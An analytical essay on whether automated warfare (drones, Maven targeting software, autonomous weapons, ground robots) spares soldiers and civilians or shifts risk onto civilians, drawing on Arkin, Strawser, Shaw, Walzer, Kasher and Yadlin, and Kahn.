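# Does automating warfare lower the human cost of war or move it onto civilians?

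## What is being automated, and how the human cost of war is counted

Automating warfare means handing combat tasks from people on the battlefield to machines. A person may steer the machine from afar, software may help choose targets, or the machine may act alone once switched on. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) listed the attractions for the American military. One soldier could do the work of many, operations could cover larger areas for longer, and troops could strike from further away, so fewer of them might die. The paper left open how to protect noncombatants adequately.

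Supporters of automated warfare say that machines spare soldiers and, by striking more precisely, civilians too. Critics say that the danger moves to civilians, and that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers fight more often. The two sides often have different machines in mind or count different deaths.

### What the machines do

Bächle and Bareis (2025) observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that the phrase "autonomous weapons" can refer to drones, robot soldiers, ships and even computer viruses. It is clearer to ask what a person still decides when a machine attacks.

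A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, usually steered by a person from a distance. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* describes a system made up of an aircraft with sensors and weapons, a ground control station, a satellite link, and crews who can keep missions going around the clock. One pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member works the sensors. Short-range drones are much smaller and cheaper. Soldiers fly them near the front, often through the drone's own camera (first-person view, or FPV). A person picks the target with both types.

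Target-selection software proposes people or places to attack and formally leaves the decision to a person. The American military's main example is Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it works. Image-recognition models scan live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A user then selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before.

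Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement quoted at the start of a study of such software by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of them beforehand, and many teams may have shared the work, but this pace is why the definition needs the word "formally".

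An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), its sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and it fires when the reading matches a general profile, such as that of a type of military vehicle. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Landmines work this way, and so do the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The definition excludes drones that only lock on to a target their operator has already chosen, and software that advises a human.

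Until recently, armed forces generally used such weapons, apart from mines, only against military objects such as incoming missiles and radars. But on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that nobody was steering it. The drone was one of a group of about six. Investigators found cameras but no antennas in the wreckage of the drones, and none of the group was sending radio signals. Each carried a small Nvidia computer. The computer in the drone that killed the three people held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. A person apparently chose the general destination, a petrol station, and left the final choice of what to hit to the machine.

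That account rests on Ukrainian officials and experts, although reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones. It is also unclear what killed the three people. Andrew Kramer, who reported the strike for *The New York Times*, wrote that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station. If so, they died in a crash, and the drone's target selection may have played no part. This was not the first report of its kind. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim, which it treats as unconfirmed, that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

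Ground robots are uncrewed land vehicles, and most are not used to attack. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that about 19 of every 20 robot tasks in one Ukrainian brigade are supply runs or evacuations. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier. The trip took some 12 hours. A short-range drone hit the robot, which lost contact for a while, but the soldier survived. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, according to Ганжа (2026), in *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів*. Some robots do fight. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes an assault by armed robots that Russian drones defeated.

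A single attack can involve several of these machines, as when software finds a target in video from one drone and a pilot hits it with another. Diplomats have also struggled to draw boundaries between them. On 4 September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of parts "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "capable", read literally, could include sensors and analytical software that might supply data to such a weapon.

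### What counts as human cost

The most obvious human cost of war is soldiers' deaths, but an army that buys drones wants to protect its own troops and seldom considers the enemy's dead. Civilians killed by weapons are counted as direct deaths. Indirect deaths come from the hunger, disease and collapse of services that war causes, such as when a diabetic dies after running out of insulin or a baby dies because it was born far from a working hospital. Researchers usually estimate indirect deaths by comparing the number of people who died with the number who would have died in peacetime, so the estimate depends heavily on the peacetime figure they assume.

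Casualties include the injured as well as the dead. Most comparisons between weapons count only deaths, because a death is easier to define than an injury. A weapon that maimed more people but killed fewer would look humane by that measure. Displacement, the flight of people from their homes, is a cost in itself and a cause of indirect deaths. It also distorts casualty figures, because strikes on a town whose residents have fled kill few civilians, however careless the attacker.

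### Who counts as a civilian

According to the ICRC's *Civilian person*, the laws of war define a civilian in a war between states as anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, a population's spontaneous armed resistance to an invader. In a civil war, a civilian is anyone outside both the state's forces and the organised armed groups. When someone's status is in doubt, the attacker must treat that person as a civilian.

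A count of civilian deaths can include lawful killings and leave out unlawful ones, because civilian status and legal protection from attack are separate. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains that civilians who join directly in the fighting remain civilians but lose their protection from attack for as long as they take part. Every Casualty's *Victim status*, guidance for people who record war deaths, notes that soldiers in enemy hands remain soldiers even though the law forbids attacking them.

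The hard cases come mostly from civil wars, where fighters may wear no uniform. Someone might carry ammunition for an armed group one day and farm the next. A text in the ICRC's online casebook notes that if everyone who is not a combatant is a civilian, then in many such wars the enemy consists entirely of civilians. To avoid this, the ICRC does not count members of armed groups as civilians if their continuous role is to fight, though telling them apart from civilians is very difficult in practice. Its guidance on what amounts to taking part in hostilities calls this one of the "most difficult, but as yet unresolved issues" of the law.

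The rule about doubt covers an attacker's decision to fire, not how researchers later classify the dead, and researchers differ. Suppose 100 people die, of whom 40 are certainly civilians, 30 are certainly fighters, and 30 cannot be identified. The civilian share is 40 percent if the unidentified were all fighters and 70 percent if they were all civilians. This is one reason counts of the victims of American drone strikes differ so widely.

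### Why the counts are uncertain

Even the number of deaths is often unknown. Some bodies lie under rubble or in places observers can't reach, and armies tend to keep their own losses secret. Organisations that document victims individually produce a minimum count, which rises as more evidence comes in. Household surveys produce estimates, often with a wide margin of error. Comparing a minimum count from one war with a survey estimate from another can produce a false trend.

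Linking a death to a particular kind of machine is harder still. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The strike therefore counts as either zero or three civilian casualties, depending on whether a tally follows the military or the survivor. The Pentagon also keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms aided, so outsiders could not calculate the rate of civilian casualties per Maven-aided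 strike even if they knew every victim.

### Four measures and how they mislead

The usual measure of precision is civilian deaths per strike, which depends as much on where the strikes fall as on the weapon. If an air force sends drones after lone vehicles in the desert and crewed jets after buildings in cities, the drones will have the better record even if they are no more accurate. The measure also depends on how strikes are counted. Two missiles that hit the same house a minute apart may be counted as one strike or two, and the rate is half as high if they are counted as two.

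Another measure is the share of strikes that kill or injure at least one civilian. A strike that wounds one civilian counts the same as one that kills fifty. The share can also fall because an army fires more. If 10 of 100 strikes harm civilians and the army adds 100 strikes on empty trenches, the share drops from 10 percent to 5, even though the same number of strikes harm civilians.

The civilian share of all deaths, which people have used to support large claims about the history of war, can mislead when machines replace soldiers. If fewer soldiers die, the share rises even when the number of civilian deaths stays the same. It can also fall because large numbers of conscripts were killed.

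Counting total deaths avoids these problems, since each person is counted once. But a total does not show who died, and it grows with the length of the war and the size of the surrounding population, which have little to do with the choice of weapon. Judging how a machine affected the total requires an estimate of how many people would have died without it.

### How the total can rise while each strike kills fewer

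The total is a product of three numbers:

*total deaths = number of wars × attacks per war × deaths per attack*

This is true by definition if the last two are averages and "attacks" includes every use of force. (Indirect deaths need a separate estimate.) It follows that if deaths per attack fall by half, the total falls only when the number of attacks across all wars less than doubles.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. An army fights the same war twice, once with crewed aircraft and once with drones. The example leaves out enemy combatants to keep the arithmetic simple.

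| Invented figures | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 300 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2 | 1 |
| Civilian deaths | 200 | 300 |
| The army's own soldiers killed | 100 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 300 | 310 |
| Civilian share of deaths | 67% | 97% |

Civilian deaths per strike halve, but total deaths rise from 300 to 310 because 90 fewer soldiers and 100 more civilians die. The result depends on the number of strikes. With fewer than 200 drone strikes, fewer soldiers and fewer civilians would die than with crewed aircraft. Between 200 and 290, total deaths would fall but more civilians would die. This is risk transfer, in which the army lowers the danger to its own soldiers by means that raise the danger to civilians. Above 290, total deaths would rise too.

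A defender of drones could fairly object to the first column. Without drones, the army might have shelled the other 200 targets with artillery, and the deaths from that shelling would belong in the comparison too. The extra strikes might also end the war sooner. A critic would reply that the extra strikes happened because they had become cheap and safe for the side that ordered them, and arithmetic can't settle this disagreement.

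People disagree on three separate questions. The first is whether machines spare soldiers, including when the enemy also has machines. The second is whether machines spare civilians or only make each strike look cleaner. The third is whether they lead to more fighting, through more attacks in each war or more wars.

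## The case that machines make war less deadly

### Keeping soldiers out of danger

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, published a well-known moral defence of armed drones, "Moral Predators", in 2010. He argued that a commander who can use a drone for a just mission has a duty to do so. He based this on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, quoted in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). Other things being equal, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose that person to a deadly risk. Such a risk is acceptable only if it helps achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. A drone removes the pilot's risk. As long as that protection does not stop the pilot from acting justly, Strawser concluded, "we are obligated to employ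 UAV weapon systems" (armed drones).

The principle is most persuasive in bomb disposal, a comparison Ryan Jenkins makes in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). If a robot can deal with a bomb as well as a technician can, an officer who sends the technician risks a life needlessly. Such robots have already saved many lives, according to Arkin and Sukhatme. Strawser saw drones as one more step in "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". On that view, someone who accepts the longbow, the cannon and the high-flying bomber would need a special reason to object to the drone.

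Strawser's principle compares two ways of carrying out the same mission. Olsthoorn points out that armed forces can also use drones where they could not use a crewed aircraft, such as for targeted killings in Pakistan or Yemen. The alternative there may be no strike at all, and a drone strike kills more civilians than no strike. A supporter can reply that this is an objection to the order rather than the drone, since the principle covers only good goals and so excludes an unjust killing whatever the weapon. Olsthoorn finds separating a drone from its use "somewhat artificial", because being able to kill without risk leads armed forces to use drones in questionable operations. His objection leaves the duty intact for missions that would have gone ahead anyway, but the principle gives no way to predict how many extra missions there will be.

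The philosopher Michael Walzer objects that soldiers must try to spare civilians even at some risk to themselves, and a drone pilot takes no such risk. Olsthoorn asks what the point of the risk would be if it left civilians in more danger. After the Kosovo war of 1999, the ethicist Martin Cook observed that NATO's bombing would have been more precise if its aircraft had flown lower, where the danger to crews was greater. A drone can fly low and slowly with nobody on board, so its pilot does not have to choose between personal safety and a good view of the target.

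In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some will. This kind of defence could hold even if total deaths rose slightly, but a drop in deaths might not be enough to support it if the wrong people bear the remaining risk.

### Holding fire

A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is an attacker or has missed the sign. Waiting could get the soldier killed. If a robot is there instead, the worst result of waiting is the loss of the robot.

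Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons can make war less deadly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that such machines do not need self-preservation as a "foremost drive", so they have no need to shoot first and ask questions later. He went further in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, saying they can "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant". ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) relays one of his examples, in which a robot pilot spots a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, holds fire, and later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

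Remotely piloted drones share part of this advantage, since their pilots are safe and can watch a target for hours. But holding fire depends on the orders, and a machine ordered simply to attack would not wait. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a defence industry figure who told *New Scientist* that the autonomous drones in a Ukrainian test around 2024 were ordered to destroy anything in a given area. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, makes a similar point about the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. In an interview, Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubts that it was fully autonomous, because people had already decided that it should attack gas tanks.

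Some critics think current orders work against protecting civilians. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams, a news site, that "a sole focus on achieving maximum lethality" cannot be reconciled with protecting them. The campaign group Article 36 wrote in 2026 that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh harm people have actually suffered.

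Arkin's example also leaves out the drawbacks of waiting. A large drone costs millions of dollars, and its owner may not want to lose it while waiting to be certain of a target. A short-range drone is cheap, but its battery is small and most models destroy themselves when they attack. A pilot whose drone is nearly out of power can either lose it without hitting anything or attack the best target in view.

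Even granting all this, supporters of machines can reasonably argue that machines would make careful orders protect civilians better. Commanders already give such orders, but frightened soldiers sometimes break them, and a machine that reliably follows instructions would not. Cruel orders would also meet less resistance, so supporters should expect the same machine to have very different records in different armies. A good record in one army would not show that the machine is safe in another.

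### Fear, revenge and mercy

Arkin argues more broadly that people are bad at obeying the laws of war and that future machines could do better. His evidence comes mainly from a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent of the troops thought all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating people, and those who had lost a team member also reported more violations.

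A machine does not get angry or mourn a friend. Arkin adds that it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and that a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some of them. A machine could also avoid what he calls "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit each new fact to what they already believe. He thinks this played a part in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Software can make a similar mistake, though, because an image classifier may confidently assign an unfamiliar object to one of the categories in its training data.

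Human Rights Watch objects that emotions also stop people from killing. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which opposes autonomous weapons on several human rights grounds, it says that these weapons lack "emotions like compassion that can generate restraint to violence" (quoted in Common Dreams). Olsthoorn retells the story of the writer Robert Graves, who as a soldier in the First World War decided not to shoot an enemy he saw bathing, though the law would have allowed it.

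Arkin's paper contains stronger evidence for this objection. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions, though 80 percent had the chance. Historians have since doubted these figures, which come from the army historian S. L. A. Marshall. Still, if many soldiers quietly avoid killing, a force of machines would lack that restraint. Arkin's robots might then make civilians safer but kill more enemy soldiers.

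The argument also depends heavily on why armies kill civilians. Arkin lists a dozen reasons, taken from the scholar Hugo Slim, including revenge, recklessness, collective punishment, genocidal hatred and the belief that killing civilians helps to win. He writes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. Using machines would therefore help prevent cases like a soldier shooting a villager after a friend's death, but would do much less to prevent collective punishment, which is usually a policy. A machine can carry out a vengeful order without feeling vengeful. The survey also doesn't show how many civilian deaths soldiers' anger causes, because it asked about beatings and damaged property.

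Arkin's argument does not necessarily apply to drones with a human pilot. He worries that people who kill from thousands of kilometres away feel less of what they have done, which he calls "numbed killing". Peter Lee, who studied British Reaper teams, disagrees. In a passage Olsthoorn quotes, Lee writes that the crew of a low-flying jet may be more emotionally detached than a Reaper crew, whose cameras may stay on the same people for much longer.

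### Recognising a civilian

A robot can spare civilians only if it can tell who they are, as Arkin acknowledged. He said it was "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed. The problems he listed as unsolved include writing software that can reliably distinguish combatants from noncombatants and turning the laws of war into rules that a computer can apply in real time.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, debated Arkin at the United Nations in 2014. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported his view that robots could not tell combatants from noncombatants and lacked the common sense to make such judgements on the spot. Human Rights Watch (2024) repeated the first point in a submission to the UN Secretary-General.

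Cameras and image recognition have improved greatly since Arkin and Sharkey began arguing, but better images solve only part of the problem. Software can learn to recognise a rifle, but in a civil war the man holding it may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. The attacker must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and no sensor can measure that. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, says the law requires "qualitative context-dependent assessments" of such matters. The briefing is about software that advises people, but the same legal duties apply to attacks with autonomous weapons.

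Defenders reply that not every weapon needs to recognise people. In an interview introduced by Small Wars Journal's *The Principle of Distinction in the Autonomous Age* (2026), the scholar Nathan Wood argues that the debate should move from generalities to particular systems. Examples from Sparrow, who favours a ban, help to show why. The Israeli Harpy flies around until somebody switches on an air defence radar, then crashes into it. An American anti-ship missile compares ships with stored profiles and picks the most valuable. Few civilians own air defence radars or are near warships at sea. Arkin's cemetery case is much harder, because the robot must recognise both the tank and the crowd, and then give the crowd more weight.

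The critics' position has also become more specific. In September 2026, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft UN text that combines prohibitions with regulations (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The organisation's 2025 report also makes an objection that does not depend on casualties, arguing that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity even if they never made an error.

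### Smaller warheads and more reviewers

The argument from precision applies to drones already in use. Strawser noted that drones fly lower than crewed aircraft, which should make their targeting more accurate, and that operators can steer some of their missiles after launch. The Other Side of History, a blog that summarises his paper, calls this "fire, observe, and update", in contrast to "fire and forget". If a child walks into view, the operator may still have time to steer the missile away.

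A precise weapon can also carry less explosive, because it does not need a large blast to make up for a miss. The radius at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's weight. A warhead with one eighth of the explosive therefore does the same damage over about half the radius and a quarter of the area. In an evenly spread crowd, it would kill about a quarter as many people, though the real reduction would not match this ratio exactly because flying fragments also kill.

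But precise guidance only helps a missile hit the house the crew aimed at. If the crew aimed at a family's home because of bad information, an accurate missile will kill the family.

Supporters argue that review can catch mistakes caused by bad information, because officers and lawyers far from the battlefield can watch a drone's video and question a strike before it happens. If each reviewer catches half of all mistaken targets, three reviewers working independently would miss only one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). But if all three watch the same blurred video and read the same intelligence, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second and third reviewers will add little.

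Software can make this worse. Human Rights Watch's briefing describes automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output even when it is wrong, and notes that the interface may give users no sign that the underlying data are poor. Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and does not oppose them, yet ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* introduces him with the view that the real risk is less about killer drones than about "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

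Supporters can fairly say that this describes careless use, and that software that finds targets faster could leave people more time to check each one. But some armies plan to use the time saved to attack faster. British forces tested a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and Human Rights Watch reports that the system's promoters presented it as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. Military automation is promoted for both long observation and rapid attack, but only long observation supports the claim that machines spare civilians.

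### The Gatling gun

The hope that machines will make war less deadly is older than computers. Richard Gatling, an American inventor, patented a hand-cranked gun with rotating barrels in 1862, during the American Civil War. In an 1877 letter explaining why, he wrote that he had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the front and the wounded, sick and dead come back, and that most of the dead had died of illness and exposure, not in battle. He reasoned that if one man with a fast gun could do the fighting of a hundred, armies could be much smaller and fewer men would face battle and disease.

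Armies grew instead. In 1914 the European powers sent millions of men to war, and automatic successors to Gatling's gun killed a great many of them.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that robots will fight bloodless wars with each other. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the "ugly reality" is probably that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". A government whose robots have all been destroyed still has its territory and its people, and it can refuse to surrender until it starts losing those too.

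Gatling's reasoning also resembles Arkin and Sukhatme's case for military robots, which they think could spare a government from conscription. Gatling wrongly assumed that armies would shrink. A government whose soldiers each do the work of a hundred can send fewer of them, or send just as many and fight on a larger scale. An enemy with the same gun pushes it towards the larger scale.

One precedent can't support a much broader conclusion. European armies also grew because of conscription, railways and industry, and artillery killed more soldiers in the First World War than machine guns did. A Reaper's pilot, unlike Gatling's gunner, does not have to be on the battlefield. Scharre's example is also one where the hope of saving lives failed. Bomb-disposal robots fulfilled that hope, partly because making technicians safer doesn't lead anyone to plant more bombs for them to defuse.

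Gatling's letter is weak evidence of his motives, since he wrote it 15 years after the patent and had guns to sell. The same caution applies to what arms makers say now. Sankaet Pathak's company, Foundation, makes armed robots and says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract. In *Killer robots are on the horizon*, Duncan quotes Pathak as saying that the company's goal is "to protect innocent people".

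### What the position predicts

Each part of the case has consequences that evidence from real wars could confirm or contradict.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance protects soldiers | An army that replaces people with machines loses fewer soldiers on the same tasks, even against an enemy with machines | Enemy drones kill as many soldiers as the army's own machines save |
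| Machines can wait | Drones kill fewer civilians per strike than jets, artillery or ground raids against similar targets under similar orders | The advantage disappears once targets and orders match |
| Machines feel no fear or revenge | Killings by frightened or angry troops become rarer where machines take over their tasks | Most civilians die in planned attacks, which machines carry out as ordered |
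| Precision and review cut errors | Civilian harm falls as crews watch for longer and more people check each strike independently | Harm per strike stays the same or rises as targeting speeds up |

The long record of American drone campaigns allows a comparison between drones and other weapons, and Ukraine's use of ground robots is a test of whether machines save soldiers' lives when both sides have them.

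Arkin's claim about autonomous weapons is harder to test because it concerns future machines and he gave no date, so a bad record today would not refute it. A fair trial would give autonomous weapons and trained soldiers the same task and orders, with civilians present, and count the mistakes of both. A test in which drones destroy everything in an area cannot make this comparison, because there are no civilians for the drones to spare.

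## The case that the danger moves to civilians

Critics who say that automated warfare moves the danger to civilians often treat three processes as one, though each kills different people and can happen without the others. In risk transfer, an army protects its soldiers by fighting from a distance, and its mistakes kill civilians who live near the enemy. In a change of targets, an enemy that meets only machines on the battlefield attacks the civilians of the country that sent them. In a multiplication of targets, drones make surveillance and strikes so cheap and safe for an army that it attacks more people, in more places and for longer.

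### Errors made from a safe distance

Martin Shaw, a British sociologist of war, drew the idea of risk transfer from the wars that the United States and its allies fought after the Cold War. *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004) describes forces that bombed from high altitude or fired from long range and left as much of the ground fighting as possible to local allies. This kept their own people almost out of the enemy's reach, but crews sometimes hit the wrong building or vehicle and killed anywhere from a handful of people to fifty or more, in what Shaw calls "small massacres". Nobody planned any particular one, but planners knew that some would happen and chose the method anyway, so he considers the transfer of risk "deliberate and systematic".

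Shaw adds that governments worried less about indirect deaths, which are harder to blame on anyone. He reports that in the 1991 Gulf War, Western forces directly killed about 3,500 civilians, while between 60,000 and 111,000 died from the health effects of wrecked infrastructure.

Shaw's clearest case is Kosovo, which he calls a pioneering example of risk-transfer war in *The Kosovo War Ten Years After* (2009). From March to June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to make it withdraw the Serbian forces that were killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians. NATO used only air power, which avoided the political exposure at home that, according to *Casual War* (2000), inevitably comes with sending ground troops. Enemy fire killed nobody on NATO's side. Shaw estimates that the bombing killed about 500 civilians and 1,000 Yugoslav soldiers. The legal philosopher David Luban, in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*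 (2011), puts the dead at no fewer than a few hundred soldiers and more than a thousand civilians, perhaps several thousand. Civilians were a third of the dead by Shaw's count and probably a large majority by Luban's.

NATO's count of zero combat deaths doesn't measure how much danger moved from aircrews to civilians. That would require estimating how many civilians would have died if the crews had accepted more risk. Luban relays reports that high-altitude bombing killed more civilians than low bombing would have. The pilots who bombed a convoy of refugees had mistaken it for a military column and might have seen their mistake from lower down. But flying lower would not have prevented the deaths in two other strikes. By the American account, the bombs that killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade hit their intended target, but intelligence officers had the wrong address. NATO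 also meant to hit the Serbian television station where 16 people died.

A defender of the campaign would also argue that an invasion would have meant artillery and fighting in towns, and might well have killed more civilians than the bombing did. A committee set up by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found no basis for a formal investigation of NATO. Shaw accepts that these Western wars directly killed far fewer civilians than Korea or Vietnam, and probably more fighters than civilians. But he objects that armies reduced the risk to civilians only as far as they needed to avoid bad publicity, not as far as they could. Roberts, in *The Laws of War After Kosovo*, gives some support to both sides. He writes that NATO's leaders saw from the start that keeping civilian deaths low was very important, partly because they claimed to be protecting Kosovo's people and partly because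 international opinion would not have tolerated a war on civilians.

Kosovo has limited bearing on drones because they can fly low without endangering a crew. Luban assumed that fighting from a distance harms more civilians than fighting at close quarters, but he allowed in a footnote that drones with "science-fiction capabilities" might reverse this. Soldiers can now fly a small camera drone up to a window and look inside before anyone fires.

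If risk transfer applies to drones too, an army that protects its soldiers better should kill more civilians for each target it attacks. The explanation would fail for drones if they killed fewer civilians than crewed aircraft or infantry in a like-for-like comparison, though it could still be right about high-altitude bombers.

### Must soldiers take risks for the other side's civilians?

Whether risk transfer is wrong depends on how much danger soldiers ought to accept. Luban shows that the choice between shelling a neighbourhood from afar and sending soldiers in on foot is hard to describe neutrally. Shelling shifts danger onto innocent people if soldiers ought to face danger to spare civilians, but if an army may put its soldiers' safety first, those who go in on foot are doing more than their duty.

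Walzer's view, mentioned in the last section, revises an old doctrine called double effect. It holds that soldiers may attack a military target even if they foresee that civilians will die, provided they do not intend those deaths and the deaths are not out of proportion to the military gain. Walzer thought this was too lenient, and added that soldiers must take steps to avoid killing civilians, even steps that endanger themselves. His example is Frank Richards, a First World War soldier ordered to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although any Germans could then have come out shooting.

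Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, reached a different conclusion in 2005. As Luban summarises their view, an army should put civilians' safety above its soldiers' if the civilians are its own nationals or live in territory under its effective control. Otherwise, it should put its soldiers' safety first. They argue that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and that the state owes its citizens protection.

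In a 2009 essay quoted in South Jerusalem's *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009), Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit answered that this was "wrong and dangerous" because it erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants. They imagined that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had captured a kibbutz that the Israeli army had to retake. In successive versions, the people trapped inside are Israelis, American Jews who support Israel, American Jews who came to protest against it, and Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Margalit and Walzer argued that if soldiers must take risks for the Israelis, they must also take risks for each of the other groups.

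Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that Israel controls the territory the kibbutz is in, so the case calls for police methods. In territory Israel does not control, they argued, soldiers must accept burdens to spare civilians, but those burdens need not include danger to themselves. Before and during its 2008–2009 operation in Gaza, the Israeli army dropped leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning phone calls. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. They also pointed out that some people stay after a warning because they are old or sick, fear looters or have nowhere to go. Checking whether people have left will probably put soldiers at risk.

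The dispute resumed when Kasher and Yadlin, in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), asked why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour who chose not to evacuate. They put the first responsibility for civilian deaths on the fighters who hide among civilians. In *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin* (2016), Walzer agreed that these fighters bear the first responsibility but denied that they bear all of it. He described Kasher and Yadlin's position as "zero" extra risk for soldiers and his own as "some risk". He also thought they had already conceded his point by accepting the rule of proportionality, because it will sometimes forbid the attack that is safest for soldiers and leave only a more dangerous one.

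That reply works only if the attack has to happen. An army can also satisfy proportionality without endangering its soldiers if it calls off the attack, though this leaves the enemy free to strike the army's own citizens. Walzer admitted that "some risk" gives officers no precise guidance. According to Luban, the law is no more precise, since it requires soldiers to do everything feasible to avoid unintended civilian casualties but never defines "feasible". It does not, however, distinguish between civilians by nationality. McMahan, in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, adds that giving priority to soldiers' safety could be plausible only for those fighting a just war, since people fighting for unjust aims cannot be entitled to kill extra civilians to protect themselves. That restriction is hard to apply because nearly every army believes its cause is just.

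Robots could resolve some of these cases. If a robot can check whether a family is still in a house, no conscript has to take the risk that Kasher and Yadlin refused to impose, so both sides should want the army to send the robot. A commander who has a robot available but shells the house without sending it can no longer justify the shelling by the safety of the troops. The underlying disagreement still matters when no robot is available or when the robot cannot tell who is inside.

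### Kahn's paradox

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, raised a different problem in 2002 in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong, including conscripts who do not want to fight. Kahn bases this right on the threat that each side's soldiers pose to the other's. Armies have good reason to protect their soldiers, but if one army becomes so well protected that its enemy cannot hurt it, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves and lose that right. Their work then resembles policing, and police may use force only against people who are guilty or pose a threat.

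One reply, which Strawser also made, is that armies have always tried to fight from a safe distance. Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity* traces this back to the first thrown rock. Kahn could answer that archers usually had to fear the other side's arrows. A harder objection is that enemy fighters can threaten people other than the person who fires at them. A militant preparing to launch a rocket at a town threatens its residents, even if he cannot harm the pilot of the drone above him. On this reading, an army that faces no risk still has a licence to kill enemy fighters who endanger somebody, but that licence looks much weaker when the fighters are hiding from an army that has come to their country to find them.

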